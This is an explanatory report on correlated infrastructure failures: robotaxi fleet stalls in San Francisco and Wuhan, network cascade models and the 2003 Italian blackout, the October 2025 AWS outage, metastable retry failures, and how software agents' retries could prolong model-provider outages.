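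Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. In the example, this would mean cutting the surge short. An early suspension would have been unpopular, because the blackout had also reduced train and light-rail service and people needed another way home. But cars waiting at intersections were of little use to passengers, and the later Waymo acted, the more cars it had to bring in through the jam.

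### Stalled cars as one system

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, saw another problem in photographs of the blackout, which showed some robotaxis blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he argued that to clear such a jam, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, or several at once. That is difficult if the company's software and staff treat each car as an independent case.

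Suppose three cars are lined up at a dark intersection, each with an open request. If staff answer the last car first, it is still stuck behind the other two. By the time the front car gets its answer, traffic may have changed and the last car may need to ask again, which would waste the staff time used on its first request.

Wasted answers can lengthen a delay considerably. In the invented example, suppose a quarter of all answers go to cars that cannot move and have to ask again. Staff then resolve only 30 requests a minute, and the backlog grows to 2,100. Since 10 new requests still arrive each minute, clearing it takes 105 minutes instead of 60, so a 25% loss of useful capacity makes the recovery 75% longer.

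Smith labelled part of his argument as speculation. Before Waymo had explained the incident, he suggested that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have sorted and assigned requests poorly. In its account, Waymo confirmed a backlog but did not say whether poor sorting made it worse. The company later told city supervisors that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, which suggests that it saw room for improvement.

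His central point holds even if the speculation is wrong. When one stopped car blocks another, the order in which staff help them matters, and only someone who can see both cars can choose the right order. This supports more central coordination during a jam, but that coordination would also make the fleet more dependent on the staff and connections already under strain, unless nearby cars could work out the order themselves.

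### Wuhan, March 2026

Wuhan is one of the main cities for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and officers and company staff went out to deal with the cars.

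Police confirmed that many cars had stopped and could not move, and reported no injuries. They attributed the disruption to a suspected "system failure" but did not specify which system, and were still investigating the cause. The widely repeated figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). In July, 数智研究社's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) put the number at 80 to 100.

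Some of the cars stopped in dangerous places. Lu Guanggu, a passenger, said his car had halted on an elevated section of a ring road (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His journey, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

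Passengers had trouble getting help, as San Francisco's dispatchers had. Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered, and the app still showed his trip as active. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency help system responded. Another passenger said that the emergency button repeatedly disconnected him and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third reached an agent within seconds, who told him to get out and promised a refund. The help lines apparently still worked but were overloaded or unreliable.

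### What caused the Wuhan outage

The leading explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's backend, the central computers that monitor and support the fleet. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. An industry source quoted in the Chinese press suggested that an unexpected event had triggered a safety check, which would have stopped the cars by design. Both explanations could be right, since losing the connection could have triggered the check.

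Zhu's reasoning is better evidence that the cars had a shared cause for stopping than that any particular cause was responsible. A faulty software update or a bad map sent to every car could also stop them together. Apollo Go had suspended its Wuhan service in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The message about a network issue and an agent's similar statement to a passenger favour the lost connection, but both came from customer service that night, before anyone had investigated. By July, 数智研究社 was describing the lost connection as fact without naming a source.

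FintecDaily reported on 5 September 2026 that Baidu had not disclosed the cause of the March failure or the changes it had made, and had not answered questions a reporter sent on 26 August. No explanation appears to have followed, although Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the findings of an official investigation. In August, Baidu added network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts to a list of known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride, but the list is too general to be evidence about what happened in March.

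Without an explanation, no one can judge whether the fault could recur. If the cars did stop because they lost a connection, the incident differs from the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars waited for staff who were too busy to answer. Fewer requests or more staff would have helped in San Francisco. More staff would not help cars that cannot reach them, so those cars need either another connection or the ability to get out of traffic on their own, which a draft Chinese safety standard completed in June 2026 would require.

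The fleet also took much longer to return. Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April, and passengers could order cars again only in early August, in three districts. Meanwhile, China had stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that this freeze had ended by late July. After the August restart, cars ran mainly on suburban roads, away from the busy centre. Users in one district completed trips, while others in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without a car accepting it.

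The four months may include the investigation, work on the cars and the time officials needed to regain confidence, so they don't measure how long the technical repair took. No one has published a breakdown. Waymo was carrying passengers again the next afternoon and could explain its failure within days.

### San Francisco, July 2026

On the evening of 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for Independence Day fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, and afterwards traffic barely moved in the Presidio, the parkland at its southern end. Dozens of Waymo cars were stuck there, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them.

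Waymo said "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted several vehicles, and told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed. No one has reported a server failure or a power cut at the traffic signals. Each car had its own battery, so a fault in one could not drain another. The batteries ran down on the same evening because the cars were stuck in the same jam. An electric car in stationary traffic still uses power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, and it cannot reach a charger.

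Many cars can therefore fail from a common cause, such as a holiday crowd, without sharing a server. A diagram of a company's systems can show shared computers but not the crowd. Dispatch practices also affect how many cars get stuck in such a jam. A company that sends many cars to collect passengers from one event exposes them all to the same delay, much as the false orders in Moscow gathered taxis in one district.

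The cars also added to the congestion that was trapping them. Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic and crowds, then "became immobilized in travel lanes" by the end of the show (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, also blamed it for many of the obstructions. But the streets were already crowded, and the city's transport agency apologised for its own failures that night, so Waymo was not the only cause. No published study separates the delay the robotaxis caused from the delay they suffered.

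A lost connection may have contributed. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service, as often happens when a large crowd overloads a network. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. His description fits both the December backlog and the leading theory about Wuhan. But neither Waymo nor the city has confirmed that the cars lost their connection on 4 July, so the lost connection remains a plausible guess.

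The cars with flat batteries were harder to recover than most of those that had stalled in December. A car that needs only an answer can drive away once it gets one, but a car without charge needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. Lurie's letter also cited reports that the manual overrides meant to let emergency crews move the cars had not worked properly, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

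Waymo's changes after the blackout could have done little on 4 July. Marking a region as having a power cut reduces questions about dark signals, but signals were not the reported problem that day. A company that fixes only the cause of its last failure remains exposed to failures with other causes. Lurie therefore asked the state to make companies prove in advance that their fleets could cope with large incidents in general.

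A simpler precaution is to take the cars off the road before trouble starts. After its cars caused traffic backups during flooding, Waymo paused all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, ahead of further storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Parking the fleet keeps it out of the way of ambulances and requires no new technology. But it works only for events that someone can foresee, such as the storms and the fireworks, and not for those like the substation fire. It also takes the service away from people who may rely on it. Smith made this objection in July, when residents were calling for a ban on robotaxis at large events. He accepted short-term restrictions in some situations, but pointed out that a hospital technician still has to get to work.

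## How does one infrastructure failure cause others?

In the robotaxi outages, many cars stopped because they all depended on one thing, such as the remote staff who confirmed crossings. In a cascade, by contrast, each failure causes further failures, so the parts that fail last may have nothing in common with the part that failed first. Failures can spread because a failed part pushes its work onto others, because parts stop once enough of their neighbours have stopped, or because two networks depend on each other. Researchers have modelled all three on simplified maps of nodes and links, where a node might stand for a substation, a server or an agent, and a link for a power line or a data connection.

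### Overload

Suppose five links share a flow equally and each can carry 100 units. If the total flow is 400 units, each link carries 80. When one fails, the other four carry 100 each, which is exactly their capacity, so no others fail. If the total flow is 425 units, each link carries 85, and losing one raises the load on the other four to about 106 each. That exceeds their capacity, so all four fail and the flow stops.

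When one of $n$ links fails, the others can absorb its load if the links were running at or below $(n-1)/n$ of capacity, but above that level they all fail too. Five links can therefore safely run at up to 80%, and ten at up to 90%, because a larger group spreads the extra load more thinly. To survive two losses at once, five links would have to run at no more than 60%. On a normal day, a system just above its limit looks almost the same as one just below it.

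In 2002, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, extended this idea to networks in which traffic takes particular routes. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, so a node's load is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Each node has a capacity in proportion to its normal load:

$$C_j=(1+\alpha)L_j.$$

Here $L_j$ is the load on node $j$ when everything works, $C_j$ is the most it can carry, and $\alpha$ is its spare capacity as a fraction of $L_j$. In the five-link example, $\alpha$ is 0.25 at a load of 80 and about 0.18 at 85. When a node fails, traffic moves to the new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, traffic shifts again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

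On a map of the internet with 6,474 nodes, the failure of a randomly chosen node rarely started a cascade once spare capacity exceeded 5%. Most nodes carry little traffic, so most failures shift little traffic to other nodes. Simulated networks that spread the load evenly also held up better than those that concentrated it.

*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the same rule to links instead of nodes and found that the overloaded links were often far from the broken one. An operator who watches only the area around a fault could therefore miss where the failure will spread next.

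### Thresholds

A part can also fail because enough of its neighbours have failed, even if it receives no extra work. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each node a threshold, the fraction of its neighbours that must fail before it does. With a threshold of 18%, a node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours fails only after two of them do, because one in six is about 17%.

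Watts called a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. A single failure can spread across the network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected group that reaches much of it. Once these nodes fail, sturdier nodes have several failed neighbours and fail too.

Adding links gives a failure more routes to spread, but it also reduces each neighbour's influence on a node. With the 18% threshold, very large cascades were possible only when nodes averaged roughly one to six neighbours. Near the upper end of that range, almost every failure died out immediately, but a rare one spread to nearly the whole network. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials, this happened once. A tester who stopped after 500 trials would have had about a 60% chance of missing it and wrongly judging the network very stable.

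Watts wanted his model to explain fads and social movements as well as infrastructure failures, but he acknowledged there was too little data on the sizes of real cascades to say which systems follow it. The rule fits some computer systems, such as a group of database servers that stops accepting changes when too few respond. It might also fit agents that adopt an error once enough other agents repeat it.

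### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need communications for control, and communications equipment needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this as two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node is paired with a node in the other network, and if one fails, its partner fails too.

A node also needs to belong to its network's giant component, the cluster of connected nodes that spans the network. In the model, smaller fragments are useless because they are cut off from this cluster. A node therefore works only if it and its partner each belong to the giant component of their own network.

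The cascade starts when a random share of the nodes in one network fails and a fraction $p$ survives. The failed nodes' partners in the other network fail too. Some surviving nodes are now cut off from the giant component, so they fail, as do their partners in the other network. This breaks more connections there, and failures spread back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

The critical threshold, $p_c$, is the smallest surviving fraction that leaves any giant component at all. For random networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, it depends only on the average number of links per node, $\langle k\rangle$:

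$$p_c=\frac{1}{\langle k\rangle}\ \text{for one network,}\qquad p_c=\frac{2.4554}{\langle k\rangle}\ \text{for two coupled networks.}$$

The single-network value is a standard result that Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) gave for comparison in a preprint of the same title. Coupling makes a large difference to how many random failures the nodes can survive:

| Average links per node | Losses one network can survive | Losses two coupled networks can survive |
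|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 38.6% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 75.4% |

With fewer than about 2.46 links per node, the coupled networks have no giant component even before anything fails.

As more nodes fail, a single network loses its giant component gradually, but coupled networks lose theirs suddenly. The next table shows why by following the cascade round by round, using the formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues for very large networks with an average of four links per node. It compares initial losses of 38% and 39%, which fall on either side of the threshold for collapse.

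| Stage | Still working after an initial loss of 38% | Still working after an initial loss of 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | 62% | 61% |
| Round 1 | 55% | 54% |
| Round 2 | 47% | 45% |
| Round 3 | 43% | 41% |
| Round 4 | 41% | 39% |
| Round 5 | 40% | 37% |
| End | 37% | 0% |

Whether the coupled networks initially lose 38% or 39% of their nodes, the damage slows after the first few rounds, so an observer at round 3 would have trouble telling which would survive. After a 38% loss, each round of failures is smaller than the last until the cascade stops. After a 39% loss, the rounds shrink but don't stop, and eventually they grow again and destroy what is left. An uncoupled network that lost 39% of its nodes would keep about 54% of them working.

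Hubs, nodes with far more links than most, help a single network survive random failures. They hold the network together, and they are few enough that a random failure is unlikely to hit one. Coupling reverses this effect because a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links. A handful of failures can cut off that partner, and the hub then fails too, however many links it has. For the same average number of links, a network with hubs also has more poorly connected nodes, which drop out early. Simulations with 50,000 nodes and an average of four links per node confirmed that coupled networks could survive fewer losses when the number of links varied more widely.

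### The 2003 blackout in Italy

On 28 September 2003, a power failure left about 55 million people in Italy without electricity, some for up to 18 hours, Swissinfo reported. Buldyrev and colleagues presented the blackout as a real case of two networks bringing each other down. UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, published the official inquiry's findings in 2004. Its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* described something closer to the five-link example.

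| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | A Swiss power line running at about 86% of capacity arcs to a tree and shuts off |
| 03:11 | Swiss coordinators telephone Rome and ask Italy to import 300 megawatts less |
| 03:21 | Italy completes the reduction, but a neighbouring Swiss line stays overloaded |
| 03:25 | The neighbouring line, which has been running at around 110%, also arcs to a tree and shuts off |
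| About 12 seconds later | The remaining connections fail and Italy is cut off from the European grid |
| Two and a half minutes after that | The Italian grid collapses |

An overloaded line heats up, lengthens and sags towards whatever is below it. The neighbouring line could tolerate its overload for about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know about that limit, and it stayed overloaded for 24. UCTE concluded that the pumps at Italian storage plants should have been switched off. They were using about 3,500 megawatts, more than ten times the reduction that the Swiss coordinators requested. Italy was importing about a quarter of its power. When the connections failed, its own power stations could not make up the difference, and many shut down.

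Buldyrev and colleagues wrote that during the 2003 Italian blackout, failing power stations disabled parts of an internet network, which caused more power stations to fail. They illustrated this with a model that used maps of both networks and linked each internet server to the nearest power station. In the model, losing one station could start a cascade that broke up both networks. But the links were assumed from distance, so the illustration shows what could happen under the model's rules, not what happened during the blackout.

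Their source for the blackout, *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), makes the narrower claim that communication failures impaired the system for controlling the grid and hampered the restoration of power. The paper's simulation used the Italian internet backbone for public research and tested only the effect of power loss on communications. In the simulation, a fault in the grid could have a considerably larger effect on the internet network, even when the two were only moderately coupled.

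UCTE named four main reasons for the blackout: the first line could not be reconnected, the response to the overload was slow and inadequate, the Italian grid became unstable, and trees stood too close to the lines. It did not list a communication network failure. The blackout is therefore good evidence for a cascade of overloads and some evidence that losing communications can delay repair, but weak evidence that the two networks brought each other down.

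### What link maps leave out

In their 2010 paper *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack objected more broadly to topological models, which represent a network only by which nodes connect to which. Some of these models assume that a failed node passes its load to its nearest neighbours. In a power grid, however, electricity redistributes over all available paths according to physical laws, so a distant line may take most of the load while a neighbour takes none.

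They tested the difference on 40 areas of the eastern US grid with a total of 29,261 nodes. In each simulation they removed up to ten nodes and measured the damage in three ways. The two topological measures were the average distance between pairs of nodes and connectivity loss, the average share of power stations that a node can no longer reach. The third measure was the size of the blackout in a model that calculated power flows and disconnected overloaded lines.

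Across all the simulations, connectivity loss and blackout size had a correlation of 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for about 23% of the variation in blackout size. When nodes failed at random, the correlation was 0.210, and connectivity loss accounted for about 4%. Many simulations with a connectivity loss below 10% ended in very large blackouts. The power-flow model was a simplification, and the comparison did not use records of actual blackouts. But the model included the overloads that drive real cascades, so its disagreement with the link maps is a serious problem for them.

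Hines later worked with Korkali, Veneman and others to test how coupling affects a grid. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) simulated the 2,383-node Polish grid after a random 5% of its nodes had failed. It compared a topological model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues with three versions that calculated power flows and let a control centre use the communication network to relieve overloaded lines.

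| Version | What happens to communications or power | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Topological model | Failures pass directly between the networks | Less robust |
| Reliable batteries | Communications keep working during a power failure | More robust |
| Imperfect backup | The more power an area loses, the more likely its communications are to fail | More robust |
| No separation | Losing communications immediately shuts down local power | Less robust |

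In the topological model, the communication network can only do harm, because the model omits the network's benefits. When a control centre can use the network to reduce the load on an overloaded line, coupling the power grid to it usually helps. Coupling becomes harmful again if losing a connection immediately shuts down the connected equipment. Korkali and colleagues considered that case unrealistic for power grids, because their designers try to prevent it.

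Link maps may still help an engineer choose between broad designs. In the same study, the topological and power-flow models ranked five kinds of network in almost the same order of robustness. But a map is a poor guide to how much damage a particular failure will do.

### Weaker coupling

The sudden collapse in the 2010 model also depends on every node needing a partner in the other network. But some power stations can work without outside communications, and some communication sites have their own power. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore models networks in which only some nodes need a partner. It found that when few enough nodes do, the giant component shrinks gradually as the initial damage grows, much as it does in a single network.

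Suppose two random networks have the same average number of links per node, and every node in the first depends on the second. The collapse is sudden only if more than about 21% of the nodes in the second network also depend on the first. Making the other 79% or so independent would prevent the sudden drop, but failures would still spread between the networks, and enough initial damage could still break them up.

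This finding may not carry over to infrastructure spread across physical space, where most links are short. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studied two coupled lattices, where each node connects only to its neighbors, and found a sudden collapse at any level of coupling above zero. Real power networks have some long lines and are not perfect lattices, so they probably fall between the two cases.

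Links that share work, unlike links that create a dependency, can make large failures less likely. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a modest number of links to a second network cut the chance of a very large cascade in the first by 70%, because the second could absorb some of the extra load. With too many links, overloads from the second network outweighed that benefit. A backup connection can therefore reduce or increase a system's risk, depending on how much spare capacity the connected system has.

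### Evidence from real outages

Testing these models against history is difficult because outage records include the time of each failure but often not its cause. *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (2025) describes a common solution of treating failures that occur close together, for example within an hour, as one cascade. This rule would correctly group the two Swiss lines that failed 24 minutes apart, but it could also wrongly group lines that the same storm knocked down separately. When there are too few records, researchers supplement them with simulated cascades, whose behaviour depends on the simulator's assumptions.

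*Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (Graham, Webster and colleagues, 2026) simulated storms on a standard test grid with an added communication network, 446 components in total. The storms' severity was based on 525,360 US power outage records from 2015 to 2023. Each storm disabled a cluster of neighbouring substations and the communications equipment there, and the simulation then followed the failures from one network to the other.

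| Simulated event | Components that failed at first | Further components affected |
|---|---|---|
| Inland natural disaster | 68 | 25 |
| Moderate coastal storm | 90 | 21 |
| Coastal winter storm | 111 | 18 |
| Extreme coastal storm | 158 | 21 |

The cascades stopped within three steps and added between 13% and 37% to the initial damage. The smallest event had the largest cascade, so the differences in total damage came mainly from the storms themselves. The damage was far less than the collapse in the 2010 model, partly because each part of the communication network had backup routes to two control centres and components could run at a reduced level instead of failing outright.

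Graham and colleagues used the outage records only to set the relative size of the storms. They converted the number of customers affected into a number of damaged substations with a scaling rule that they said was not a physical conversion, and their networks did not match any real region's. The results are therefore better evidence that backup routes can contain a cascade than that actual grids have enough of them.

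Recent work also supports the objection to link maps. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review, includes a simulation of the power grid covering the United States and southern Canada in which three initial failures led to damage far away. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that topological assumptions can mislead because failures also spread through dependencies among operators and equipment. These studies use more realistic networks than the early models did, but a realistic network does not by itself confirm that the simulated cascade would happen.

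### When the models apply to AI agents

AI agents fail in this way only if they depend on the part that failed. Software agents with no substitute model halt when their provider fails. Korkali and colleagues considered this kind of dependence unrealistic for a power grid, but it is ordinary for these agents.

The sudden collapse of coupled networks requires dependence in both directions. When a cloud region fails, the invoice assistants that depend on it stop, but the failure usually goes no further because the region does not need them to run. This is a common-cause failure, like most of the robotaxi outages. A loop could form if a cloud company used agents to repair its servers and ran those agents on the same servers. A small loop of this kind occurred during San Francisco's blackout, when firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a robotaxi that was blocking them.

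Providers also need enough spare capacity to absorb the load when another provider fails. Suppose three model providers have equal capacity and share all agents equally, and every agent can switch when its provider fails. By the rule from the five-link example, each provider can then run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity, or the two survivors will be overloaded. With only two providers, the limit is half. A backup provider protects a single agent very well, but if thousands of agents switch to their backups at once, they can overload the remaining providers and spread the failure. Unlike a power line, an overloaded computer service can avoid failing by rejecting some requests, but agents that keep retrying those requests add to the load.

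Finally, repair must be slow compared with the spread of the failure. In all three models, failed nodes never return to service. This assumption is reasonable for a grid that collapses in minutes and takes most of a day to restore, but much less reasonable for a program that restarts in seconds. The Swiss operators had about 15 minutes to relieve the neighbouring line, and relieving it enough in that time would probably have prevented the blackout. Robotaxis meet this condition in some failures but not others. Most of the cars that stalled in San Francisco in December needed only an answer, while those with flat batteries in July needed a tow.

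## What happens when the services behind software agents fail?

A single program can restart in seconds, but the cloud services it depends on may take many hours to recover, even after engineers have repaired the original fault. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted customers for fourteen and a half hours, although engineers fixed the first fault in under three. AWS published an unusually full account of what happened between that repair and full recovery. AI companies have also explained several failures of services that agents use, but their reports contain little about what the agents did next.

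### An empty address record

The outage began in AWS's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database in which customers and many of Amazon's own services store information. Programs find the database through DNS, the internet's directory that converts names into numerical addresses. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so AWS updates the address records automatically. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that losing one does not stop the updates.

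Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
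4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which removed every address from the record.

Programs could no longer look up DynamoDB's address, so new connections failed from 11:48 p.m. The deletion also prevented the automation from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. AWS ran several Enactors for resilience, which does protect against the loss of one. But this fault required two working Enactors, so a design with only one could not have failed this way.

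Engineers traced the problem to the address record by 12:38 a.m. and restored it by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, once their computers had discarded stored copies of the empty record.

### Why the outage lasted another twelve hours

More than four-fifths of the disruption came after that repair. AWS rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on its physical servers. To start a new virtual machine on a server, AWS needs a lease on that server, a temporary record that a management program must keep renewing. The renewals depend on the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired, and AWS could not start new virtual machines on the affected servers. Virtual machines that were already running kept running.

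When the database came back, the management program tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers. The work took so long that attempts timed out, and new attempts joined the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. Engineers tried several remedies before they found one that worked. As each system recovered, it passed a burst of delayed work to the next.

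| Pacific time, 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore DynamoDB's addresses, and lease renewals begin to pile up |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the management machines |
| 5:28 a.m. | Every server has a lease again, and some new virtual machines start |
| 6:21 a.m. | A backlog of network settings leaves new machines without working connections |
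| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers stop health checks from automatically taking capacity out of service |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual machines start normally, without limits on requests |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's main period of disruption ends |

AWS's load balancers, which spread requests across many machines, ran the health checks. New machines that had not yet received their network settings alternated between failing and passing, so the checks kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This slowed the checking system and triggered an automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service.

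An agent already running on a virtual machine could have carried on if it needed none of the failed services. An orchestrator that starts a fresh machine for each task would have been unable to start new tasks. AWS's service for issuing temporary credentials also had errors until 1:19 a.m. and again from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m. An agent whose credentials expired during the second period could have lost its permission to act six hours after engineers repaired the address record.

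Customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell behind. But customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, had trouble in every region because Redshift looked up one type of user account in Northern Virginia. The customer support site switched to another region as planned, then locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system that failed to respond, but this system responded with wrong information. A fallback that starts only when a service stops responding can fail to start when the service gives wrong responses.

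The effects reached the public too. The messaging app Signal was out of action for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

### How retries keep a service down

The pile-up of lease renewals resembles what Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In such a failure, a temporary shock overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the shock has passed. Retries are a common cause. It is sensible for a single program to retry after a lost message, but when thousands of programs do so, the added load can keep the system from recovering.

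In a hypothetical example, a model service can process 1,000 requests a second and agents send it 600. Each agent waits ten seconds for an answer, then tries once more. The service goes down for a minute and returns to a long queue. By the time it processes a request, the agent has stopped waiting and no longer uses the answer. Because each request is now sent twice, the service receives 1,200 requests a second, which is more than it can process, and the queue keeps growing even though the original fault is gone.

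In general, let $\lambda$ be the rate of new requests, $C$ the service's capacity and $r$ the number of retries after each failure. If every attempt fails, the load is $\lambda(1+r)$. The service can get stuck when this exceeds its capacity, or

$$\lambda > \frac{C}{1+r}.$$

| Retries after each failure | New requests a second that a service with a capacity of 1,000 can safely accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 1,000 |
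| 1 | Up to 500 |
| 2 | Up to 333 |
| 4 | Up to 200 |

At 600 requests a second, the service in the example has 40% of its capacity to spare on a normal day and shows no sign of danger. The calculation assumes that the service works through its queue in order and never discards abandoned requests. A service that does discard them wastes less capacity and is harder to push into lasting overload.

Engineers can end a metastable failure by reducing the incoming load or emptying the queue. At 4:14 a.m., AWS reduced the load and restarted the management machines, which cleared their queues. AWS does not use the term "metastable failure", but its account closely fits the definition because the overload sustained itself for nearly two hours after the database returned at 2:25. AWS later said it would limit incoming work in some of its systems based on queue length.

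Bronson and colleagues wrote that these failures are "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict". In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) used public incident reports to identify examples at more than one company. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combined queueing formulas, simulations and small working imitations of a service to predict when it would become vulnerable. They demonstrated the method on an example far simpler than a cloud region with hundreds of interacting services.

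### How agents could add to an overload

It is unknown whether AI agents have ever prolonged an outage in this way. The reports from AWS and OpenAI document no such case, so the risk is an inference from how people commonly build agents.

Retries can multiply when several layers of a program each make them. Suppose the code that contacts the model tries each request up to three times, the agent tries each step up to three times, and the orchestrator tries each task up to three times. One piece of work can then produce 27 requests. If every agent behaved like this, the service in the example would be safe only below about 37 new requests a second. A person usually gives up after a few error messages, but an agent working overnight may keep retrying until it reaches a programmed limit.

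A strict limit on retries would remove most of this danger. If agents could send only one retry for every ten new requests, retries could add at most 10% to the load, and the service would be safe up to about 909 new requests a second.

Switching providers moves the load elsewhere and may increase it. An agent partway through a long task has to send its accumulated instructions and results to the new provider. The old provider may have stored some of its earlier processing of that material, but the new one has to process all of it, so the first request after a switch can take more computing than the request it replaces.

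Starting new copies of an agent can also duplicate work. An orchestrator that gets no response from an agent may assume it has crashed and start another. If the first agent was only waiting, both will resume when the service returns, and an invoice assistant might pay the same bill twice. Conventional automation caused a related problem during the AWS outage. When credentials expired on some Redshift machines, Amazon's software tried to replace the machines, but the replacements could not start. Some customers' systems stayed unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 26 hours after the address repair.

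The closest documented case at an AI company involved ordinary software. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026, a configuration change made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared component, using up capacity that other services needed. One of those services limited how many requests customers could send to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When it failed, Codex users received the standard error code for sending too many requests, although they had not. A program that acts on this code will slow down, which helps during an overload, but its owner may waste time looking for a fault in the wrong place.

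### Outages at model providers

OpenAI's incident reports are the most detailed public record of why a model provider's services fail. Seven reports from March to July 2026 describe quite different faults.

| Date in 2026 | Duration | Cause | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 30 minutes | Queued capacity changes ran all at once | Errors on several models |
| 2 June | 2 hours 15 minutes | Repeated connections used up shared capacity | Slow responses, refused Codex requests, failed logins |
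| 14 July | 40 minutes | A routing change overloaded some machines | ChatGPT's website failed for some users |
| 19 July | 57 minutes | Loss of one database copy overloaded the rest | Errors in ChatGPT and Codex |
| 21 July | 22 minutes, then 10 | A supplier restarted a database | New logins failed |
| 23 July | 6 hours 42 minutes, with a recovery in between | A supplier's network maintenance went wrong | Errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the service for developers |
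| 25 July | 51 minutes, then 34 | An incompatible configuration update | Failed logins and other errors |

All the faults were outside the models. The models depend on logins, databases, networks and software that assigns them computers, and a failure in any of these can stop an agent from using a model. Six of the seven incidents affected Codex, and five occurred within twelve days in July. The reports don't include the number of failed requests, so they are a poor basis for comparing how severe the outages were.

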